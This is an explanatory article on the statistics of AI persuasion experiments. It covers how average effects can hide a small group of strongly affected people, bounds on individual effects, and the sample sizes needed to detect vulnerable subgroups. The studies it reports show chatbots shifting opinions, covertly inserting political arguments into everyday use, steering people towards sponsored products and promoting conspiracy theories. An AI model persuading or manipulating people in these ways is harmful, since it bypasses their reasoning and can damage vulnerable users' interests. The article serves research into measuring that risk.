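# Uneven effects and vulnerable subgroups in AI persuasion experiments

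## What an average effect can hide

AI persuasion experiments measure how far a message or conversation written by a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, changes what people think or do. Researchers have run them on government policies, election candidates, conspiracy theories, investments and food supplements. They usually report the average treatment effect, which is the mean difference in outcome that the persuasive treatment causes across everyone in the experiment. This average does not show whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot. Much of the worry about persuasive AI concerns smaller groups, such as people who know little about the subject, trust the machine, or have nobody else to ask.

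### A typical experiment

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used the usual design. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each participant rated a position on British policy on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with an AI told to argue for the position, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral, non-political topic without trying to persuade them. This last group was the active control. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, all participants rated the position again.

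The difference between a person's two ratings, the pre–post change, means little on its own. Suppose someone answers 40 before the conversation and 52 after it. The AI may have caused all 12 points, or the person may have read the question more carefully the second time or clicked carelessly the first time. People in the control group change their answers too. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the gap between their mean second ratings estimates the average effect of the persuasion. Researchers also adjust for the first rating, which removes much of the noise from different starting points. In Hackenburg and colleagues' two main experiments, the gap between the AI group and the control group was 13.9 points.

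The size of an average effect also depends on what the control group gets. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a set of nine experiments from Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave their control group cards that argued for one side instead of a conversation. Their results therefore show how much more an AI influences people than a one-sided text does, which is a harder test than comparing the AI with small talk.

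### Average, individual and subgroup effects

Each participant has two possible second ratings: Y(1), the rating they would give after the persuasive conversation, and Y(0), the rating they would give without it. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because each person either has the conversation or does not. Putting the same person through both conditions does not solve the problem, because the order of the conditions can itself affect their answers, as Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) note in *Causal quartets*.

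The average effect avoids this difficulty because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so researchers can estimate the mean of Y(1) from one group and the mean of Y(0) from another. They cannot use this method to estimate effect heterogeneity, which is the spread of the individual effects around their mean. The same average is compatible with very different amounts of heterogeneity.

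An average effect of 2 points can mean that every participant moved 2 points. It can also mean that 4% of participants moved 50 points and the other 96% did not move at all, since 0.04 × 50 = 2, or that half moved 12 points towards the AI's position and the other half moved 8 points away from it. Gelman and colleagues graphed cases like these, all with the same average: a constant effect, mild variation, wide variation in both directions, and an effect that is usually zero but large for a small subset. The people in that subset, whose individual effects are far larger than the average, make up the tail.

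When an outcome is yes or no, a small effect can't be shared equally by everyone, because each person's outcome either changes or doesn't. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a drug that raises survival from 30% to 55%. Out of 1,000 patients, the drug might save 250 and make no difference to the other 750, or it might save 350 and kill 100. The same reasoning applies to whether people sign a petition or send money to a stranger.

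Researchers cannot see individual effects, but they can compare groups. A subgroup effect is the average effect among people who share a characteristic measured before the treatment. Statisticians call this a conditional average treatment effect. In the notation of *Causal Inference* (2025), it is E{Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x}, the mean individual effect among people whose characteristic X has the value x. A characteristic that predicts a larger or smaller effect is a moderator, and the difference between the effects in two subgroups is an interaction. For example, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, estimated that AI-written messages for a smoking ban and an assault-weapons ban moved strong Democrats about 5 points further than strong Republicans. This analysis was exploratory, meaning that researchers choose it after seeing the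 data. Researchers are less likely to mistake a chance pattern for a real difference when an analysis is prespecified, meaning that they fix it beforehand.

If the 4% who move 50 points all belong to the tenth of the sample that knows least about the issue, the effect is 20 points in that tenth and zero among everyone else. An ordinary comparison of the two groups then has a good chance of finding the interaction. If the 4% are instead spread evenly across every characteristic on the questionnaire, the effect is 2 points in every subgroup, and no comparison of subgroups will reveal the tail. A study can therefore find no moderators even when people react very differently.

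The DeepMind experiments illustrate two ways an apparent moderator can mislead. Akbulut and colleagues asked about trust in AI at the end of the session. A participant whom the AI has just convinced may report more trust as a result, so a link between trust and persuasion could run in either direction. They also found that participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most outcomes, but they pooled the conditions and compared raw rates. If people in one country donate more readily whatever they have read, their rate will be higher even if the AI affected them no more than anyone else.

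### Why the shape matters for risk

An election result may depend little on whether everyone moves 2 points or 4% of people move 50 points. If opinions are spread evenly over a 100-point scale, the uniform shift moves about 2% of people across the midpoint, and the concentrated shift moves at most 4%.

The two cases have different consequences for the people involved. A 2-point rise in confidence in a fraudulent investment will not lead most people to move their savings. A 50-point rise can turn someone's firm doubt into firm belief, which they may act on. In the concentrated case, 40,000 of a million users would have a rise that large. A safeguard for this 4% would remove the whole effect, if anyone could identify them.

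As Gelman and colleagues stress, an average also depends on who is included. If survey panels contain few people from the tail, the same chatbot will have a larger average effect on a population that contains more of them. The average also depends on how many people were exposed to the arguments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot slipped arguments about universal basic income into ordinary use, but 40% of the treated group never saw one. The average effect of 0.034 standard deviations (the usual unit for the spread of answers) includes these people. If their views did not change, the average effect among the rest was about 0.057, which is still small but two-thirds larger because of exposure rather than susceptibility.

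Average effects vary widely by setting and are no longer small in all of them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the single messages Bai and colleagues tested in late 2022 moved policy support by 2 to 4 points, and that conversations about the 2024 US presidential candidates moved preferences by 2 to 3 points. Effects in recent conversations about policy issues often reach 10 points or more. The leading models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* had effects of roughly 9 to 12 points.

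Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likens a 10-point shift to entering a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it. The comparison helps show the size of the shift, but it assumes that the average describes a typical person. A 10-point average would also arise if one person in five moved 50 points and the rest did not move at all.

### Three meanings of "vulnerable"

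The word "vulnerable" can mean several things. It can mean that the same message moves a person further than it moves others, or that the person moves against their own interest, for instance towards a worse product or a needless treatment. It can also mean that the same movement does the person more harm. If two people each send £500 to a fraudster, one may lose a holiday while the other loses the rent. A person can be vulnerable in one sense but not another. Someone who knows nothing about pensions and moves 40 points towards a sensible one is highly persuadable and better off for it.

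Most experiments measure only how much people's views change. In the policy studies, the researchers choose which side the AI argues, and nobody establishes which opinion would serve the participant. For a matter of public policy, there may be no answer. Akbulut and colleagues come closer to addressing self-interest. They separate process harm, which an AI does whenever it tries to bypass a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for that person. But they measure outcome harm indirectly, through changes in belief and small decisions about a bonus payment. The investment funds and supplements were fictitious, and each offered a trade-off, such as a stronger effect against a greater risk of side effects, so moving towards either supplement was not clearly against a participant's interest.

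The gap is partly deliberate because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, research ethics forbid experimenters to cause real harm. Researchers also can't simply infer effects on behaviour from effects on attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) cites research from other fields in which the two did not always correspond. To identify the person who loses the rent, a study would have to record people's circumstances and follow what happened to them, which an opinion scale doesn't do.

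### Who might be moved further

Low knowledge of the issue has the clearest theory behind it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) summarises the elaboration likelihood model, a long-standing account of persuasion. According to this model, people weigh arguments when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues such as the apparent credibility of the source. Prior knowledge is part of that ability. People who know little also tend to have less settled opinions. Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income partly because they expected few Americans to hold firm views on it. Under the same theory, though, people who can follow the facts might be easier to convince if an AI persuades by presenting many of them.

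Trust in AI may make people easier to persuade in a more direct way, because someone who considers a chatbot reliable has less reason to check its claims. Velez and colleagues point out that people are familiar with the chatbot they use every day, and that it often draws on their earlier conversations. This could increase their trust and make the chatbot more persuasive than the unfamiliar one a participant uses in a survey.

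Lonely people may have fewer friends or relatives to contradict the AI, and may spend more time with it. Distress may leave people with less attention for weighing an argument and a stronger wish for any relief it offers. Either older or younger people could be more vulnerable, since older people may have less experience with chatbots and more savings to lose, while younger people may hold their opinions less firmly. Some of these reasons concern the harm that follows persuasion rather than how much someone's views change, so an older person with savings could be at greater risk without being easier to persuade. All of these reasons are hypotheses, and Akbulut and colleagues left the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work.

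### Variation between studies is something else

A meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies, normally reports variation between studies, which is easy to confuse with variation between people. Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Each estimate compared AI with human persuaders rather than a control group, so the result measures AI's lead over people, not its total effect. The pooled lead was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The result is also dated, since the newest model in those studies was Claude Sonnet 3.7, and by 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had reported that AI beat champion debaters.

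Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which is the share of the variation among estimates that goes beyond what chance in sampling would produce. It describes differences among the 12 estimates, not among the 17,422 people behind them, so it isn't evidence that people differ widely in how persuadable they are. The researchers tested whether the language model, the format of the conversation and the subject could explain the variation. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but the researchers warn that with so few estimates their statistical model may have fitted noise.

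Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents repeat the meta-analysis in *AutoSynthesis*. The agents chose eight studies, one of them irrelevant, and found an average lead of 0.14 with an I² of 88%. The average changed with the choice of studies, and results still differed from study to study.

I² reflects how much the average effects of different studies vary, so it can't show how much people within a study differ. If everyone in one large experiment moves 2 points and everyone in another moves 12, I² will be high even though people in the same experiment all reacted alike. If 4% of participants move 50 points in each of ten experiments, the ten averages will agree and I² will be close to zero, even though every sample includes a small group that moved a lot. Even a pattern across studies, such as larger effects in those with older participants, could come from the topics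 or chatbots those studies used. To learn whether older people move further, a researcher has to compare older and younger participants within the same randomised experiment.

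## What randomised data can say about the most affected people

An experiment with a million participants would estimate the average effect almost exactly but leave the distribution of individual effects unknown. The AI group gives the full distribution of Y(1) and the control group that of Y(0), but the experiment never observes both outcomes for the same person. Many pairings of Y(1) and Y(0) fit the same data, each with its own distribution of individual effects. Adding participants doesn't show which pairing is right, a problem statisticians call non-identification. The data do rule out some pairings, and for a yes/no outcome simple arithmetic shows which.

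### Bounds for a yes/no outcome

In the second of two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share of British adults who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. About 21% signed without the persuasive conversation and about 40% with it, according to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

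Let a be the share of people who would sign only after the persuasive conversation, b the share who would sign only without it, and c the share who would sign either way. Then a + c = 40% and b + c = 21%, so a − b = 19%, but the values of a and b depend on c. The share c can't exceed 21%, because it is part of the 21% who would sign without persuasion. It can be as low as zero, because 40% and 21% total less than 100%, so the two groups need not overlap. The AI therefore persuaded between 19% and 40% of people to sign and deterred between 0% and 21% who would otherwise have signed.

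| Kind of person | AI puts nobody off | The two decisions are unrelated | No one signs either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs only after persuasion | 19% | 32% | 40% |
| Signs only without persuasion | 0% | 13% | 21% |
| Signs either way | 21% | 8% | 0% |
| Never signs | 60% | 47% | 39% |

All three columns produce the same experimental results. In the middle column, signing works like a weighted coin toss, and the AI raises everyone's chance of signing from 21% to 40%. A third of people sign because of the AI, but they are no more susceptible than anyone else.

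Under the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, if a share p of people would do one thing and a share q would do another, the share who would do both lies between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. When persuasion raises the rate of a choice, the range for the share of people it moved is as wide as the smaller of the rate without persuasion and the share who still refuse with it. A large effect does not narrow this range much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book in one condition and 61.2% did in another. Switching from the first condition to the second would move between 39% and 61% of people to choose one.

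Experiments can show quite precisely how many people an AI persuaded when the act is rare, as with falling for a scam. If 1% of people would send money to a fraudster without an AI's help and 6% would with it, the AI caused between 5% and 6% of people to send money. The range is narrow because at most 1% would have paid anyway and could have been put off by the AI. The experiment still can't identify which of the victims would have paid without the AI.

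Characteristics measured beforehand can also narrow the range. Suppose half the participants already support a petition, and their signing rate is 40% without the AI and 76% with it, while the other half's rate is 2% without it and 4% with it. The overall rates are still 21% and 40%. But at most 60% of the supporters and 4% of the others can have signed because of the AI, so the maximum share of the whole sample persuaded to sign falls from 40% to 32%, and the maximum share put off signing falls from 21% to 13%.

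If researchers assume that persuasion never backfires, the answer is exactly 19%. This is a strong assumption, because some people may dislike being pushed by a chatbot, and researchers cannot test it using the signing rates.

### Bounds for opinion scales

On a 0–100 scale the question becomes how many people moved by more than some number of points, d. The mathematician G. D. Makarov proved the relevant bounds in the early 1980s for the sum of two random quantities. Fan and Park brought them into the study of treatment effects in 2010, according to *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020). In a form equivalent to the one in *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022), the share of people whose individual effect exceeds d is

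- at least the largest value, over all points y on the scale, of P(Y(1) > y) − P(Y(0) > y − d), or zero if that is negative;
- at most 1 minus the largest value, over all y, of P(Y(1) ≤ y) − P(Y(0) ≤ y − d), or 1 if that is negative.

The lower bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose 30% of the AI group end above 90, and only 10% of the control group end above 50. At most 10% of people could have ended above 90 with the AI and above 50 without it, so at least 20% must have moved more than 40 points. Similar counting gives the upper bound. If 60% of the AI group end at 50 or below, and only 5% of the control group end at 10 or below, then at least 55% of people cannot have moved more than 40 points, so at most 45% did.

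These bounds are very loose for a typical persuasion experiment. If the average effect is 10 points and answers in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25, the share of people who moved more than 40 points could be anywhere from zero to 55%. For the share to reach 55%, most people would have to move sharply towards the AI's position and almost everyone else sharply away from it. That is implausible but consistent with the two distributions. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) describes Makarov bounds as often too wide to be informative in practice.

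*Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that bounds may be narrower within subgroups. In persuasion experiments, the rating people gave before the conversation is a good variable for defining these subgroups. If second ratings have a standard deviation of only 12 among people with the same first rating, and each such group moves 10 points on average, the upper bound drops from 55% to 21% and the lower bound stays at zero. A range of 0% to 21% is of little help to a reader worried about a small tail, because it allows for both no tail and a huge one.

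The bounds are also awkward to use together. Each is the best possible for a single threshold, but the pairing of Y(0) and Y(1) that puts the most people above 40 points is generally not the one that puts the most above 50. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) confirms that no single pairing reaches the bounds at every threshold. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) points out that a whole distribution traced along the upper bound would have a mean that doesn't match the average effect the experiment measured. That paper credits recent work with finding bounds that hold for all thresholds at once, a problem that was still open in 2020.

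### Comparing the spread of answers

To say more, researchers have to add assumptions. One approach is to compare how widely answers vary in the two groups. If persuasion moves everyone by the same amount, it shifts the distribution without changing its width. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, therefore treat unequal variances (the variance is the square of the standard deviation) as evidence of effect heterogeneity. Writing D for the individual effect, the variance after persuasion is

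Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(Y(0), D).

The last term is negative if people who start out opposed move furthest, and it can then cancel the variance that heterogeneity adds. So equal variances don't show that everyone reacted alike. As an extreme case, suppose half the participants would answer 20 without persuasion and half would answer 60, and the AI moves the first half to 100 and leaves the second half unchanged. The treated ratings are then 60 and 100, exactly what they would be if everyone had moved 40 points, so no comparison of the treated and control groups could distinguish the two cases. Ding and colleagues find such an exact coincidence hard to imagine in practice, but partial cancellation is likely whenever an AI mainly persuades people who start out opposed.

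The standard F test for equal variances assumes normally distributed data and can be badly wrong when the data are not normal, even in very large samples. Ding and colleagues offer a replacement that relies only on the random assignment. Suppose persuasion moved everyone by exactly 10 points. The researcher can then fill in each missing rating by subtracting 10 from the treated participants' answers and adding 10 to the controls'. A computer reshuffles the group labels thousands of times and counts how often chance produces a difference in spread as large as the real one. Because the true average effect is unknown, the researcher repeats this for every plausible value and keeps the result that gives the weakest evidence of varying effects, with a small correction in case the true value lies outside the range tried. Applied to Head Start, an American preschool programme, the method detected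 variation in effects that the children's age, language background and earlier skills did not explain.

A finding that effects differ between people still depends on the scale used to measure them. A programme that raises everyone's pay by the same amount has unequal effects in percentage terms. A 0–100 scale of agreement has no natural unit, so going from 50 to 60 may be a smaller change of mind than going from 85 to 95. Ding and colleagues prove that when persuasion shifts the whole distribution upwards, so that the cumulative curves for the treated and control groups never cross, the scale can be stretched so that the effect looks the same for everyone.

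*Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016), a later paper also by Ding, Feller and Miratrix, splits variation in treatment effects into a part that measured characteristics explain and an idiosyncratic remainder. Randomisation is enough to estimate the explained part. The remainder, which would include any extreme effects that those characteristics don't predict, depends on how Y(0) and Y(1) are paired within each person, which is unobserved.

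### Comparing people of the same rank

A quantile effect compares ratings at the same position in each group, for instance the rating that 90% of the AI group fall below and the rating that 90% of the control group fall below. This accurately describes how persuasion changed the distribution of opinion, but it describes the effect on individuals only under rank preservation, the assumption that someone at the 90th percentile without persuasion would also be there with it. In 1997 work on a job-training programme, Heckman, Smith and Clements showed how much conclusions about individuals depend on this assumption.

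In persuasion, the assumption fails in the case that matters here, where the AI strongly affects only a few people. For example, ten people might give ratings of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 without the AI. If the AI moves the person at 15 up to 65 and has no effect on the other nine, the ratings in order become 5, 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 65, 75, 85 and 95. Compared rank by rank with the originals, five positions have risen by 10 points each. One person's 50-point change looks like a 10-point change in half the group because that person overtook four others. Quantile effects can therefore miss a small group of strongly affected people, even when the sample is so large that chance plays no part.

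### Counting people with large changes

Counting the people whose ratings rose by, say, 40 points or more between the two surveys would include many false large movers, people whose answers changed a lot although their opinions did not.

Ordinary noise produces some large changes in individual ratings. If pre–post changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to persuasion, and follow a normal curve, 2.3% of people will rise by at least 40 points even after a chat about an unrelated topic such as recycling. Regression to the mean produces more large rises among people whom researchers select for a low first rating. A low rating is often partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be closer to the person's usual view. If true opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points and rating errors have a standard deviation of 14, people who first score 30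 points below average will score about 10 points higher on average the second time without any persuasion.

The ends of the 0–100 scale limit how far answers can move in each direction. Someone who answers 5 can fall by only 5 points but rise by 95, while someone who answers 80 cannot show a 40-point rise however strongly the AI affects them. Large increases therefore cluster among opponents, whether or not opponents are more persuadable. Careless participants also produce large increases. If someone clicks at random twice, the second answer has an 18% chance of being at least 40 points higher than the first. If one participant in twenty does this, nearly 1% of the sample will look like converts as a result.

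The share of people in the control group with large changes indicates how often noise and careless answers produce such changes without persuasion. Subtracting it from the AI group's share removes much of the error, as long as noise and carelessness are equally common in both groups. A long, dense argument might tire people more than small talk does, in which case the result would still include some people whose views didn't really change.

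Subtracting the control group's share of people who rise by at least 40 points from the treatment group's share does not give the share whom the AI moved by 40 points. A small effect on everyone can produce a larger difference than a large effect on a few people. If persuasion adds 10 points to everyone's change, the share who rise by at least 40 goes from 2.3% to 6.7%, because people whom noise had already lifted by 30 points now reach 40. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, although nobody's individual effect is larger than 10. If instead 2% of people move 40 points and the others don't move at all, the difference is only about 1 percentage point, because noise pulls half of that 2% back below 40.

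Regression to the mean also affects published counts of conversions. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. Some of them began just below the midpoint of the scale, and some would have crossed it after a neutral chat. The comparison with human persuaders, who converted between 24% and 34% depending on the group, is more informative because regression to the mean affects both figures. Both still count a small step across the midpoint the same as a large change of mind.

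In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to an AI that argued for or against it. Arguing against the theory produced more large changes in belief, although the researchers found no consistent difference in the average change. This is better evidence that the distribution of belief changes differed in shape, because a larger average shift would not easily explain the result. The limit that the ends of the scale place on how far beliefs can move would not easily explain it either, at least for people who started near the middle.

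### How large a sample it would take

Suppose 2% of people move 40 points and the other 98% do not move at all. Suppose also that the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 20, and that the people who move are spread evenly across the range of noise. The average effect is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points. The individual effects have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 × 40² = 31.4, which raises the total variance from 400 to 431.4, an increase of 7.8%.

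Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. This requires the effect to be 2.8 times its standard error.

- For the mean, the number of people per group is 2.8² × 2 × 400 / 0.8², or about 9,800. Counting the extra variance in the treated group raises it to about 10,200.
- For the variance, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√n with n people per group, and the logarithm of 1.078 is 0.0755. The answer is 2.8² × 4 / 0.0755², or about 5,500.
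- For the share of people who rise by at least 40 points, which is 2.3% in the control group and 3.2% in the treated group, it is about 4,600.

So a small, extreme tail can be detected with fewer people by comparing the spread of answers than by comparing their average. This advantage can disappear when the noise has heavier tails than a normal curve, as real changes on opinion scales often do, because most people barely move and a few move a lot. If the noise has the same standard deviation but an excess kurtosis of 3 (a measure of tail heaviness that is zero for a normal curve), comparing variances takes about 13,800 people per group, more than comparing averages does.

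Some existing experiments come fairly close to these numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments included 6,489 conversations with an unconstrained AI and 1,547 control conversations. Under the example's assumptions, and counting each conversation as a separate person, that would be enough to detect the 12% rise in variance that would result if 3% of people moved 40 points.

Detecting such a rise would not prove that a tail exists. The same mean and variance would arise if individual effects followed a normal curve around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 5.6. Then about 44% of people would move slightly away from the AI's position, the rest would move slightly towards it, and only about 3 in 10,000 would move more than 20 points. Persuasion could also widen the spread by making tired participants answer more erratically. Unlike mild variation, a tail in one direction should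 also make the treated group's answers lopsided, but the limits of the scale make answers lopsided too.

### Several conversations per person

All these difficulties come from having one outcome per person. If the same people have several conversations on different issues, and software randomly decides each time whether the AI tries to persuade them or makes small talk, researchers can begin to separate stable susceptibility from noise. A careless click in March doesn't help predict the same person's answer in April, but someone who is easy to persuade should move further than others each time the AI tries to persuade them.

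The calculation uses pairs of conversations by the same person. After subtracting the average for each issue and condition, a researcher measures how strongly the leftovers from the two conversations go together, which is their covariance. Call it AA when both conversations were persuasive, CC when both were controls, and AC when there was one of each. If noise is independent from one conversation to the next, it drops out of all three. A person's general habit of giving high answers adds equally to each. What remains is

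variance of stable susceptibility = AA + CC − 2AC.

If everyone is equally susceptible, the three covariances are equal and the result is zero. The method assumes that earlier conversations don't change how people respond to later ones, and that people who return for more conversations are not unusually susceptible or resistant. It detects only susceptibility that carries over from topic to topic, so it would miss someone who resists political arguments but is easily persuaded about cures for their own illness.

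In a large sample, a few conversations per person can be enough to estimate how much susceptibility varies, but identifying which people are susceptible takes far more. If susceptibility has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, as in the example above, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 20, a person would need about 25 persuasive and 25 control conversations before the difference between their average ratings in the two conditions reflected susceptibility as much as noise.

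Hackenburg and colleagues came close to this design. In their first three experiments, 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, about four each, with a new random assignment every time. Their statistical model gives each participant a personal baseline, which accounts for a tendency to give high or low answers, but it assumes that persuasion has the same effect on everyone, apart from chance. They estimated that effects varied between human persuaders with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points when they pooled the different classes of persuader. They did not report the equivalent figure for the people being persuaded.

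Their data are public, so another team could add a person-specific effect of persuasion to the model without running a new experiment. Only roughly one in nine conversations in the first two experiments was a control, so few participants had two controls, and the estimate of CC would be imprecise. Comparing AI with human persuaders would use more data, but it would measure who is especially responsive to an AI rather than who is easy to persuade in general. The petition experiments are less useful because most people took part only once (14,779 people gave 17,950 responses) and the researchers analysed the two experiments separately. There seems to be no published estimate from an AI persuasion experiment of how much stable susceptibility varies from person to person.

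## How many participants a subgroup finding needs, and who is missing

Comparing subgroups avoids the identification problem of individual effects, because every subgroup contains some people who had the persuasive conversation and some who did not. But it takes far more participants than estimating an average effect, and it covers only the kinds of people who take part in experiments.

### The sample-size formula

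Suppose N people take part, half of them in the treatment group, and a share f of each half belongs to the subgroup of interest. Answers vary with a standard deviation of σ. The subgroup has fN/2 treated people and fN/2 controls, so the estimate of its effect has a variance of 4σ²/(fN). The estimate for everyone else has a variance of 4σ²/((1 − f)N). The interaction is the difference between the two estimates, and its variance is their sum:

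Var(interaction) = 4σ² / (N f(1 − f)).

For 80% power with a 5% test, the true difference d has to be 2.8 times the standard error, which gives

N = 2.8² × 4σ² / (d² f(1 − f)).

With σ = 20, as in the earlier examples, the totals are as follows.

| Subgroup's share of the sample | People needed for a 5-point difference | Of these, members of the subgroup | People needed for a 20-point difference |
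|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 125 |
| 20% | 3,100 | 630 | 200 |
| 10% | 5,600 | 560 | 350 |
| 5% | 10,600 | 530 | 660 |
| 1% | 50,700 | 510 | 3,200 |

An average effect of 5 points takes only about 500 people to detect.

The total sample needed rises steeply as the subgroup gets rarer, but the number of subgroup members needed levels off at about 500, because the rest of the sample is then so large that it adds almost no error. Researchers can greatly reduce the total by deliberately recruiting members of a rare group. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 2,000 participants are enough whatever the group's share of the population. But finding 1,000 members of a 1% group still means screening about 100,000 people, unless the survey company already knows who the members are.

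Adjusting for people's first ratings lowers these totals, by 64% if it cuts σ from 20 to 12. An uneven split between conditions raises them. Because so few of the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments were controls, the data give only as much precision as about 5,000 evenly split conversations. If σ is 20 and each conversation again counts as a separate person, that is enough to detect a 5-point difference only if the subgroup makes up at least 11% of the sample.

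The first row of the table gives a well-known rule of thumb that detecting an interaction half as large as the average effect takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect. Suppose an AI moves people 10 points on average, 12.5 in one half of the sample and 7.5 in the other. Detecting the average takes about 125 people, and detecting the 5-point difference takes about 2,000. Gelman (2018) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that the interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect, which quadruples the required sample, and that its smaller size quadruples the sample again. Gelman treats half the average effect as a useful starting point for typical interactions. If the two halves moved 15 and 5 points, the difference would be as large as the average, and detecting it would take only four times as many people. *How Many Participants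 Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* recommends sample sizes for 12 types of interaction, sorted by whether the effect shrinks, vanishes or reverses in the second group and how large it is to begin with.

People who worry about vulnerable users often have a much larger interaction in mind. In the earlier example, where only the least informed tenth of the sample changes its views, the interaction is ten times as large as the average effect. Allowing for the wide spread of reactions within that tenth, detecting the interaction takes about 600 people and detecting the average effect takes about 3,500. Researchers therefore need fairly few participants to find a large effect confined to a group they can identify beforehand, as long as the group isn't very rare.

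### Testing many subgroups

Researchers who do not know in advance which group is vulnerable will test several. If 20 characteristics have no bearing on persuasion and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real number of tests is often larger than the published one, because age can mean over 50 or over 65, and trust can mean the top half of the scale or the top tenth. The research-methods blog Data Colada gives a joking example in which a researcher gets a disappointing p-value of 0.14, splits the sample at the median of the participants' fathers' ages and arrives at 0.048. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference.)

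Data Colada also attributes many published interactions to the mistake of treating an effect that is significant in one group but not the other as proof that the groups differ. Suppose lonely participants move 6 points and others move 3, each with a standard error of 2. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, which chance could easily produce.

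The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple tests, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to fall below 0.0025, and detecting a 5-point difference between two halves of the sample requires about 3,800 people instead of 2,000. Methods that control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those a study reports, are less strict. In the most common version, researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. They accept every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, and the rest are well above their thresholds, researchers using this method accept the first two results, while those using Bonferroni accept only the first.

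*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a q-value beside each p-value. A q-value is the false-discovery rate, or expected share of findings that are false, if a researcher counts that result and every stronger one as findings. In the Canadian experiment, Mark Carney supporters who were already certain to vote became slightly less certain after a chatbot argued for him. The p-value was 0.023 but the q-value was 0.121, so the result fails a 5% false-discovery limit. People who answered 100 the first time also could not go up. A q-value can be lower than its p-value, so a 0.05 cutoff is not always harder to meet with q-values. In the Polish experiment, an interaction with a p-value of 0.064 had a q-value of 0.031. This can happen because the method estimates how many of the tested effects are truly zero, and q-values can fall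 below p-values when that number is low.

When a small study finds a significant difference between subgroups, its estimate is likely to be much too large, even if the difference is real. In Gelman's calculation of this exaggeration, an experiment has 500 people, enough to detect an average effect of 5 points on the 0–100 scale, and the true difference between two equal halves is 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference is 3.6, so only an estimate of at least 7 points will be significant. About one such experiment in ten will produce one, and those estimates will average 8.7 points, three and a half times the true difference. False findings are also common. If researchers run 100 tests like this and only ten of the differences are real, they can expect about one true finding and four or five false ones.

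Picking the most affected group has the same result, even without a significance test. Suppose 2,000 people fall into 20 equal subgroups and the AI moves everyone by exactly 10 points. Each subgroup's estimated effect has a standard error of 4 points. On average, the subgroup that looks most susceptible will appear to have moved 17.5 points, and the one that looks most resistant 2.5 points.

Even when a test is prespecified, a small sample exaggerates any difference that reaches statistical significance. Researchers can avoid this by using one sample to choose the subgroup and a second sample, made up of different people, to estimate the effect in that subgroup.

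### Unreliable measures of a trait

Trust, loneliness and knowledge are harder to measure than age. In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues measured trust in AI by asking people to rate a single statement, "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT", on a seven-point scale. A single rating depends partly on the person's mood, how they read the word "generally" and which point of the scale they habitually choose.

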